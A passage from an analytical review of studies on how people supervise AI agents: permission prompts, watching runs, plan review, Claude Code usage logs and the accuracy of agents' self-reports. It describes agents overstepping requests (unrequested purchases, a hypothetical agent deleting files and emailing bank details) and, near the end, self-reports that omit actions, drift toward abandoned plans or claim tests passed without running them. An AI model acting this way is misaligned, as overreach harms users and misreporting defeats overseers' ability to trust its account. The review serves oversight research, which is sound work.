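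The trial measured how often people used the narrower permissions, not whether they caught more harmful actions. Only three of the 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, but the benefit doesn't depend much on careful reading. Participants also wrote their own prohibitions, such as never sending a particular tax form to anyone, and the system enforced 45 of the 48. Yan's participants had to choose one answer for all deletions or all spending, which is much harder to do in advance. But *Options, Not Clicks* required its participants to write their prohibitions, so it isn't evidence that users would do so on their own.

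### Why the results are so far apart

The catch rate was 13.6% in one study and about 60% in another. Several explanations for the gap are plausible, but the studies differ in too many ways to say how much each contributes.

The wording of the prompts may explain the difference. Anthropic's testers had to recognise danger in a command, while Yan's participants read sentences about spending money or deleting a file. Some commands, like the one that runs `totals.py` in the invoice task, show almost nothing about what they will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes the same problem with a prompt for `python3 setup.py`. But people in Hossain and colleagues' trial did better when they saw the exact details of an action, so technical detail isn't always the problem. The difference may be that a file name and a recipient are fairly easy to understand, whereas the effect of `rm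 *.txt` depends on what else is in the folder.

The number of prompts matters less than it might seem. Yan's participants saw at most 18, too few to reveal much fatigue. But Anthropic's testers were already catching only about 17% early in a session, so their later fatigue can't explain the gap between the two groups. Filtering out harmless prompts didn't help Yan's participants. Those with model-filtered approval had ten decisions to make instead of 18 and blocked slightly less overreach.

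How often something was wrong probably matters more. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session. In Yan's study, 7 of the 18 actions were overreach, and in Hossain and colleagues' trial, half were unsafe. In those two studies, anyone paying moderate attention would have realised after a few prompts that some actions should be refused. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that habituation would be a bigger danger in real use, where violations are rare.

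The participants also had different jobs to do. Yan told people that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant". Anthropic's testers were taking part in a coding study, and each prompt interrupted their work. The participants in *Are You Sure?* also had their own tasks to finish, and one, an IT professional, missed the risk alerts while concentrating on solving problems. People who use an agent to get something done are in the same position as these two groups, so Anthropic's experiment is more realistic than Yan's on this point.

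Technical expertise doesn't explain the gap, because it should have helped Anthropic's testers outperform people from outside the software industry. In *Are You Sure?*, IT professionals were no better at noticing attacks than the other participants. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

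Finally, the studies differed in what counted as a wrong answer. Anthropic's testers had no good reason to approve the dangerous command. Yan counted approving any action that went beyond the request as a failure to block overreach, even if the participant was happy to have it. Someone who approved the travel insurance may have wanted it, and someone might decline a $25 lounge pass because of the price, without noticing that it was never part of the task. The 59.6% therefore partly reflects what people wanted and shouldn't be read as the share of agent errors that ordinary users can detect.

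Anthropic's experiment is good evidence against one common form of per-action review, in which a person busy with something else has to judge a stream of commands. In that setting, Anthropic's claim that auto mode is safer than a typical user clicking through prompts is plausible. The experiment is weaker evidence against per-action review in general. In Hossain and colleagues' trial, people approved fewer than half as many unsafe actions when the prompt restated the request and explained the consequence. Current products also lag behind the best available designs. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

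Even so, better wording is unlikely to be enough. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers still approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions, even with the best prompt and every reason to expect trouble. People can also leave a choice to the agent even when they understand it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 expert analysts work with an agent that favoured one of two defensible options, picked at random, and the analysts went along with it 86% of the time.

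Per-action review would have the best chance of working if users saw few prompts, each about something that matters and worded so that they could check it against their original request. None of these trials tested this in a long session where almost every prompt was harmless. Anthropic's method of swapping a single prompt would suit such a test well if researchers also rewrote the other prompts in the same style.

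## Experiments in which people watch a run or review its result

Anthropic advises users to follow the task as a whole and stop it when something looks wrong, instead of checking every command. Researchers have run several experiments in which people watch an agent work or review a finished run. Most of them test something slightly different, because participants judge whether the agent got the right answer, while Anthropic wants users to notice when an agent has strayed from its task or is following an attacker's instructions.

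A run can involve unsafe behaviour and still produce a correct result, or produce a wrong result without any unsafe behaviour. In the bad version of the invoice run, every total could be correct and every invoice in the right folder, but the email would still give Dana the bank details. A user who checked only the totals would see nothing wrong. In another run, the agent might misread a scanned invoice and report the wrong total without touching anything it shouldn't. People who are bad at catching wrong answers might therefore be better at catching unsafe behaviour, particularly if it involves an unfamiliar website. But they would have to find both in the same trace, so experiments on wrong answers are still useful evidence about how well people read traces.

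### Wrong answers in a finished run

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that browses the web, runs code and works with files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents. Magentic-UI's trace lists every action, with summaries and screenshots. Users can edit its plan beforehand and take over the browser, and the agent asks for approval before irreversible actions.

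In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors. These figures reflect the agent's performance as well as the person's.

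In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the trace recorded three items in the cart while the browser showed two, and the participant believed the trace. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the official website, which is close to one of Anthropic's warning signs, but trusted it anyway. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the ticket price. The agent had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be looking at the screen at the right moment.

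Most participants found the trace too long and repetitive, and some found it hard to pick up again after looking away. For the second study, the researchers therefore made three shorter displays by hand. Participants imagined that they had returned to a finished task and had to say whether the answer was correct:

| Display | What it emphasised | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
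|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's steps, in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| Citation | The answer and its justification, linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
| Specification | The task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

The comparison is rough. Each display had its own three tasks, so easier questions could explain some of the difference, and eight of the 12 participants had already taken part in the first study. The specification also took the longest to use, and participants returned to the full trace more often with it than with the other displays. Still, participants caught the fewest errors with the display that looked most like an overview of the run.

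The third study tested 12 new people on a design that combined the specification with the full trace, so that clicking on a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Participants who caught an error took about 230 seconds on average with this design and 271 seconds with the ordinary trace, although with so few people the difference could be due to chance. Accuracy was 77% with the new design and 73% with the ordinary trace. Even that small gain probably overstates the benefit, because the averages in the paper imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that accuracy was lower with the ordinary trace only because people using it also rejected two correct answers.

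When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new design, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the ordinary trace. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements raised people's confidence. They had based the check marks on the agent's account, so requirements that the agent wrongly reported as met got them too. A real product might have the same problem if it generated the checklist from the trace.

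Participants in the third study could also use a web browser freely, and many did the task again themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, so people there may accept a larger share of wrong answers than the 11 of 24 accepted in the study.

### Why a reasonable process misled people

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". The mistake is understandable, because going to the aquarium's website, finding the prices and multiplying by the number of visits is a sensible way to answer the question even if the agent reads the wrong price. A summary of the steps would look the same whether or not the agent read the price correctly.

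The same thing would happen with the invoices. The steps "extract the text, find the totals, sort the files, write a summary, email Dana" describe both the good run and the one that leaks the bank details.

The presence of evidence also reassured people. Some accepted a wrong answer without looking at all the screenshots, because the display offered one for every criterion they could think of. In the third study, participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

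Looking at the process still helped some participants. One found an error because the flowchart had no step for checking whether a reviewer had children, which the task required. Another said that an unfamiliar route made them look more closely. People also felt lost when a display showed the requirements without the steps. Following the overall pattern seems to work best when the agent leaves out a step or goes somewhere unexpected, and worst when it takes the expected steps but gets one wrong. Anthropic's two questions, about unmentioned files or websites and about a growing task, are aimed at the first kind of problem.

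Many users will see less than these participants did. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) found that coding agents' self-reports mentioned, on average, about one action in eleven.

### Silent defects in code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people who could test the agent's work as well as read it. The 36 participants, who had at least basic Python skills, each worked on six short programming tasks with a coding agent while smart glasses tracked their gaze. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two more, it contained a silent defect, which the automated checks missed. In the other two, the code failed the checks and a comment explained the problem. The researchers told all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

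Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). The researchers report that participants readily identified the visible failures. However, participants had to get a passing result before starting the next task, so a success rate for visible failures would not be comparable to the 39%.

Few people just accepted the passing checks. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did something more, but it often had little chance of finding the defect:

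| How far the participant got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came about in different ways. The largest losses were at the second stage, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them from a member's bill. A participant could expose this error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it. In five cases, participants had output that revealed an error but didn't realise what it meant.

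Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect survived, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had resolved it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair.

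Successful participants also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Neither gaze nor heart measurements reliably distinguished success from failure. This is a problem for any product that tries to confirm that a user is supervising properly, such as OpenAI's watch mode, which requires an active tab, a weaker sign of attention than gaze.

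Programming skill helped. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In *Are You Sure?*, however, IT professionals had no advantage. Both results can be right, because knowing Python helps someone test a Python function but doesn't help them see that an agent has recommended the wrong job candidate. For Cowork, the useful expertise may often be the user's knowledge of their own work. An office manager who knows what Acme usually charges could spot a wrong total that a programmer would miss, but would be worse than the programmer at spotting `rm *.txt`.

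Feedback may help too. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had worked. The share of silent defects that participants resolved then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but targeted them better. Practice could explain some of the improvement. Also, someone using an agent at work may never find out what they missed.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall it made almost no difference whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure, so the drop could easily be due to chance. It would fit a study of four software engineers, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarise,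 in which engagement with a coding assistant declined as the task went on. If the effect is real, it is a problem for people who supervise reliable agents, because they will see long stretches of correct work between failures.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether people can protect themselves by watching. A dark pattern is a design that manipulates people into a choice, such as a consent box that is already ticked. The researchers built 16 mock shopping, social media and video sites with one dark pattern in each. Twenty-two people completed the tasks on eight sites alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, on the other eight. They didn't know the study was about manipulation.

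The supervision was simulated. Participants watched a recording of Operator, which they could pause. They let it continue if they approved of what the agent was doing, or skipped the task if they disagreed.

People avoided the manipulation more often as supervisors than alone for ten of the 16 dark patterns, equally often for four, and less often for two. (In the text of the paper, the researchers describe 14 as improvements, which seems to include the ties.) It would be a mistake to give the supervisors all the credit. When Operator worked without a supervisor in an earlier part of the study, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. With a supervisor, the avoidance rate for those 11 was at least 90%. The results for the other five, where the user's judgement mattered most, were much more uneven:

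| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded choice | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Relevant information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seemed compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage comes from about a dozen people, so the individual rates are imprecise. But even when the agent stopped to ask, supervisors often let the manipulation through.

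Participants supervised Operator much as Anthropic advises. They mostly accepted what it did until it did something unexpected, such as agreeing to terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Then they often stopped the task, and so avoided some manipulations they had never identified. This is probably the best experimental support for telling users to stop when something "feels off", because users can be uneasy about an agent's behavior without knowing what a dark pattern is.

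Participants also noticed less when they supervised the agent, reporting no awareness of a dark pattern in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Four said they looked only at the item the agent picked and overlooked manipulation elsewhere on the page. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, often missing actions because the display changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice, for example by assuming it had picked the cheapest product.

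These people had nothing to do but watch. Someone who uses an agent so they can do other work would presumably notice less, even if they knew how to react to what they saw.

None of these experiments tested an agent that an attacker had taken over. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025) reports that 39 human participants were also susceptible to many attacks designed for agents that use graphical interfaces, which at least casts doubt on the idea that people will notice the attacks that fool an agent. *Are You Sure?* did use compromised agents, and most participants did not notice anything wrong.

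It is unclear how much Anthropic's instruction would improve on these results, because none of the studies told people to look for unmentioned files, unexpected websites or a growing task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants whether an answer was correct, Dissanayake and colleagues asked for working code, and Tang and colleagues deliberately did not tell participants about the manipulation. The closest comparison may be the general warning at the start of *Are You Sure?*, which is roughly what a user gets from a safety page. Few of the people who received only that warning noticed a problem. Anthropic's questions are more specific, so they might work better, but that would need testing.

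### Choosing when to check

A user who can't watch continuously could check at a few chosen moments. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out when to check if the aim is to save the user time.

Their model starts from how errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The model assumes that one mistake spoils every later step. Checking every step catches the mistake immediately but makes the user stop ten times. Checking only at the end makes the user stop once if the agent made no mistakes. Otherwise, the user has to search the whole run for the first mistake, tell the agent how to correct it, and wait while the agent redoes that step and all the later ones.

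Suppose the user has just confirmed the work so far and will check again after *k* more steps, each with probability *p* of being right. The chance that all *k* steps are right is *pᵏ*, and the chance that the first mistake comes at step *m* is *pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p)*. For each possible *m*, the model adds up the time to find the mistake, correct it, redo the work and finish the job, and weights the total by the chance of that *m*. It then adds the time for the check and the expected time to finish if nothing went wrong. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time.

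The agent's accuracy can also vary from step to step. In one five-step example, it is 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and every check, inspection and repeated step takes one unit of time. A user who has confirmed the first step should then check after the second, third and fifth.

Zhou and colleagues tested this schedule on 48 people who supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks within the task cut the average completion time from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them to a single check at the end. They shortened the task by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

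This is good evidence that a few checks can be less work than one long review, but the study did not measure whether people catch more unsafe actions. The model also assumes that a user who checks will recognise a mistake. In a preliminary study with eight people, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 runs. The most common agent error in that study was a mismatch between what the agent described and what it did. For example, one agent listed a click on 4 July as the start date for a trip, while the screenshot showed 9 July. A user who read only the list of steps would have missed the error.

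Time is also the wrong measure for mistakes that can't be undone, such as the email to Dana. Under the model, a more reliable agent would need fewer checks because repairs would be rarer, even though one bad email could do just as much harm. Zhou and colleagues suggest that designers could add compulsory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. For the invoices, that would mean one check before the deletion and another before the email.

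### Reviewing a plan before the run

The earliest time to check an agent is before it does anything. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of supervising agents with 48 people on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies were not correspondingly better at intervening successfully once such an action was visible.

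That suggests planning helps more by preventing problems than by training the supervisor. This fits the finding by Qu and colleagues that Claude Code stopped overstepping in their paired scenarios when the request spelled out what it was allowed to touch, even though no one watched it more closely.

Chen and colleagues' interviews and observations also suggest that, even when people kept control of the agent, they intervened only if they recognised while it was running that a risky moment needed their judgement. Tang and colleagues similarly found that people supervising Operator almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, but otherwise tended to let it continue.

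According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an earlier study by He and colleagues found that involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. A user who approves a sensible plan, such as "write a summary and email it to Dana", might then relax for the same reason as the people who saw a sensible flowchart.

A more detailed plan would help if it said that `summary.csv` would have two columns, one for the supplier and one for the total. The user could compare that with "totals only" before the agent moved any files. They would still have to open `summary.csv` before the email went out to know whether the agent had kept to the plan.

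## Records from deployed agents: how users supervise and what they are shown

Vendors log approvals, refusals and interruptions across millions of sessions of ordinary use, and some programmers publish their own logs. The files in these sessions are real, and users have their own reasons to protect them. But nobody has marked which actions were dangerous, unlike in an experiment, where researchers plant the dangerous actions themselves. The logs record what users did but not what they were looking at, so a user who reads the whole trace and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who was away from the computer.

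### Auto-approve and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest study of how people supervise agents. When it was published, Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. A turn is the work the agent does after a user's message until it stops.

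Anthropic concluded that experienced users still oversee their agents, approving fewer individual actions but watching the run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Cowork safety page recommends more or less the same approach, and the study is the main evidence that people supervise this way in practice. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concluded from the same study that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but rose by only four interruptions per hundred turns.

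The same two trends would appear if experienced users had only become impatient. An impatient user would turn on auto-approve to get rid of the prompts, then press Escape whenever the agent took too long. Distinguishing monitoring from impatience would require knowing what the agent was doing just before each interruption. A user who is monitoring would likely interrupt soon after the agent goes wrong, and more readily if the mistake would be hard to undo, while an impatient user would likely interrupt slow turns whether or not anything is wrong.

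Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, which helps a little:

| Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| They changed the requirements | 5% |

The corrections fit monitoring, since a user must notice something to correct it. The complaints about slowness fit impatience, although "excessive" could also describe an agent doing more than the user asked. The list doesn't include stopping a dangerous action, but it leaves out about a third of interruptions. A bigger problem is that Anthropic reports the reasons for all users together, so the published figures don't show whether complaints about slowness make up a larger share among experienced users,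 as they should if impatience caused the rise.

Longer turns could also explain part of the rise, because they give the user more chances to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a novice's prompt typically set off five actions and an expert's about 12. If every action were equally likely to be interrupted, users who interrupt 5% of five-action turns would interrupt about 11.6% of 12-action turns without watching any more closely, which is more than the 9% Anthropic observed.

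That calculation is only a rough guide. "Expert" in the later study means someone who knows the subject of the task, not someone with hundreds of sessions. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, the value of the task and several other differences, the gap also shrank to about 9% more actions for each of four steps up the expertise scale. On those figures, longer turns would raise interruptions from 5% to about 7%, roughly half of the increase.

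Anthropic mentions two other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and some of the shift may come from people discovering that they could turn the prompts off. A selection effect probably contributes too. The auto-approve figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These unusually heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

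At Anthropic, the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The employees may have been watching just as closely and finding less to correct. The interruption rate alone is therefore not proof of how closely people are watching.

### Corrections after the fact

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a check from outside Anthropic. Its dataset contains almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who chose to publish their logs, and about 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote.

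The interruption rate stayed stable over time, while the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all of the committed code (the code the programmer saved to the project) grew from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. If people had made up for delegating more by watching more closely, interruptions might have risen too. But Baumann and colleagues didn't follow individual users as they gained experience, so this is only weak evidence against Anthropic's reading.

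About one in seven interrupted turns ended just as Claude presented a plan for approval, although presenting a plan accounts for only 0.1% of all actions in the dataset. Those users interrupted the agent at a natural stopping point, when it had given them a proposal to review, rather than in the middle of a mistake.

Users were much more likely to object after a turn than to interrupt it. They pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. Objecting afterward is sensible for code, which the user can test and have changed, but it would not help with the email to Dana. Short turns may be part of the reason users object afterward instead of interrupting. Anthropic put the median turn at around 45 seconds, and Baumann and colleagues put it at about 20, so a user who looks away for a minute can miss an entire turn.

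Users can also object often and still miss important problems. They pushed back at about the same rate however much of the code the agent wrote. But when the agent wrote nearly all of it, an automated scanner found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote the code themselves. Some of the gap could come from differences between the projects. Still, security flaws usually have no visible symptoms, so users are less likely to notice them than a broken button.

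The agent can also stop to ask the user a question. Anthropic reported that Claude Code does this more often than users interrupt it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite, with questions in only about 3% of turns, and called the difference surprising. The two groups may have counted different things, since the 3% figure seems to cover only questions Claude asks through a dedicated tool. Anthropic's finding is not a reliable basis for expecting the agent to ask when it is unsure.

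### Less involvement in complex work

Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies build on its models. It took a random sample of nearly a million actions and had Claude judge from context whether a human was involved in each. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that step-by-step approval becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

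Both figures are probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's judgements, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes wrongly judged that one was, for example because the agent was processing a message that a person had written. However, a customer's staff might review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of these actions were irreversible. But it had to judge each action on its own, because it can't reliably link a customer's separate requests into one run. So it would have trouble recognising harm that builds up over several actions, like the leaked bank details.

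*AI Agent Autonomy*, a study of Claude Code by the software-analytics company Jellyfish, found a similar pattern. It classed supervision as low if the user was active for no more than 30% of a turn. Supervision was low in 9% of turns in the bottom 90% by length and in 83% of those in the top 0.1%. Much of this difference comes from turn length itself, because two minutes of typing take up most of a three-minute turn but very little of a 90-minute one. Jellyfish also couldn't distinguish users interrupting the agent from users adding information, and a user who read along silently would look inactive.

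### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August it reported 97%, without saying whether it had counted the same way both times. Anthropic acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argued that a rate this high suggests many users approve them by reflex.

The approval rate can't establish that on its own, because it depends on how many prompts deserve a refusal as well as on how carefully people read them. Suppose two users each see 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are dangerous:

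| | Dangerous actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| Careless user | 1 of 10 | 29 of 990 | 97% |

The careless user might refuse 29 harmless actions for being slow, unnecessary or not what the user wanted. The two records would look the same unless someone worked out which ten actions were dangerous.

Yan's experiment gives a more realistic comparison. People who judged every action blocked about 60% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. If only one prompt in 100 had been overreach, they would have approved about 94% of all prompts. So a group that caught most of the overreach could have produced almost exactly the approval rate that Anthropic reported in March.

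Anthropic's inference is more convincing alongside its experiment with 1,053 testers, in which the company knew which command was dangerous. In ordinary use, even someone who studied the log might not be able to tell whether a command was dangerous, because the log would include `rm *.txt` and the click that approved it, but not how much the notes in those files mattered to the user.

Claude Code users do reject other things, including 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, according to Anthropic. This makes it less likely that they accept whatever appears on the screen, but the comparison isn't like for like. A plan is a plain-language proposal about what the user wants, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. Users who ask for a plan may also be more careful in general.

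The high rejection rate does fit how people divide the work with an agent. In Anthropic's sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which commands to run. Users reviewing a plan are making the kind of decision they usually make themselves, while permission prompts involve them in decisions they usually leave to Claude.

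### Rules that remove the prompts

Many users have reduced how often they are asked for permission. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written at least one rule allowing certain commands to run without a permission prompt. About 5% of users allowed every command. Another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter, a program such as Python that executes code.

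Anthropic considers an interpreter rule essentially equivalent to allowing everything, even though it may look narrow. In the invoice task, a rule that allows any `python3` command would let action 8 run without a prompt, whatever Claude had written in `totals.py`. A user might add the rule only to avoid approving the same harmless script repeatedly, but it would also let Claude run any other Python program it writes without asking.

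At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The 25% is a better guide to everyday habits because the 62% includes people who did so only once.

These choices also affect the approval rate, which covers only the prompts that people still see. It doesn't count commands that an allow-rule lets through or anything the agent does in a session with the checks off. The 97% therefore leaves out a lot of what users let the agent do, including much of what they had decided not to review.

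They may still have been supervising, because someone who turns off the prompts can still watch the screen. However, *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes, as a hypothesis for future research, that developers who watch and interrupt read approval requests less closely.

These figures date from before auto mode became the default, so they describe a setup that many users have since left. Under automated review, far fewer requests reach the user. Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own agent, reports that only about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode interrupt the user at all. There are no comparable public figures on how often people watch a run in these modes without being prompted.

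### What self-reports leave out

Someone who returns to a finished task usually reads the agent's self-report first. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these reports with the logs of 5,851 coding sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat. The program that runs the agent records each action automatically, so the log doesn't depend on the agent's description.

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the self-report refers to. It averaged 90.6%, so the average report referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is inevitable, since the typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. A report that listed every file the agent opened would be as long as the log and no easier to read.

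Omission also gives every action equal weight. The invoice agent's report that it had sorted 46 invoices and emailed Dana the totals would cover perhaps two of the ten actions. Of the actions it left out, `rm *.txt` would matter and `ls -la` wouldn't. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted 1,148 commands of a kind that is hard to reverse, about 0.3% of all actions, but they don't report how many of those the agents mentioned, which would be more useful for a user's safety than the overall omission figure.

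Their other measure, recoverability, is how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the self-report alone. The reader was a language model that only had to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading or writing a file. The researchers compared its list with the log using an F1 score, which combines the share of the list that was right with the share of the log the list covered. The average score was 0.20 out of 1.

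Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe this as recovering roughly a fifth of the log, which may slightly overstate the result, because a reader who made no mistakes would score 0.20 by recovering only a ninth of the actions. The reader also listed types of action without naming files, so even with a perfectly scored list, a user couldn't learn which files the agent had deleted.

The reports were about equally thin whether or not the session had gone well. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a user can't judge how well a session went by how much its report includes.

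The agent's stated reasoning doesn't fill the gap either, because only 11.5% of the sessions contained a separate record of it, and those passages were typically about 40 characters long. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Reports that drift towards the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether a self-report describes what the agent did or what it had said it would do. They reduced the plan (*P*), the log (*L*) and the report (*R*) to sequences of six action types. LCS is the length of the longest sequence of types that two records share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and |*P*| is the number of steps in the plan. They then calculated:

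- Divergence from the plan: 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|
- Drift towards the plan: [LCS(*R*, *P*) − LCS(*R*, *L*)] / |*R*|

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test, but never runs the test. The log contains two of the three planned steps, so divergence is one third. If the report describes all three steps, it matches the plan completely but the log by only two thirds, so drift is plus one third. An accurate report would have a negative drift or none.

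Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median drift was zero, so reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the actual work. But drift increased as the agent departed further from its plan, with a correlation of 0.55. In the sessions that diverged most, the reports tended to be closer to the abandoned plan than to what the agent did.

Part of that correlation follows from the definitions. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the report must share with the log anything it shares with the plan, so drift can't be positive. The researchers nevertheless present the negative drift in those sessions as part of the finding. The definitions don't force drift to be positive when divergence is high, so there may well be a real effect, but the correlation probably overstates it.

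If the effect is real, it would particularly mislead users who approve a plan and then read only the report. Agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average, and a report that described the work as closer to the plan than it was would roughly match what these users expected.

However, how far an agent strayed from its plan did not predict whether the developer would later change its code. This is awkward for pattern monitoring, because it suggests that a user who stopped every run that left its plan would stop a lot of good work. An agent can change its plan many times, though, without going beyond what the user asked for.

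### Claims without evidence

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the log supported each claim that simple rules couldn't settle, and 35.3% of all claims came out as unsupported. They decided not to rely on this figure, the most alarming in their data. A person judged 99 of the same claims without seeing the model's verdicts, and the two agreed on only 56% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

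The model was much more lenient, finding support for 66 of the 99 claims, while the person found support for 36. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore describe the 35.3% as a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it. The omission figure is less vulnerable, because a lenient judge would match too many actions to the report and so understate omission.

In one case checked by hand, an agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files without running any tests. In another, an agent said it had uploaded its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no upload. The claims may not have been deliberately misleading, and some could even have been true. A user could not tell from the report, and would probably not run the tests again after reading that they had passed.

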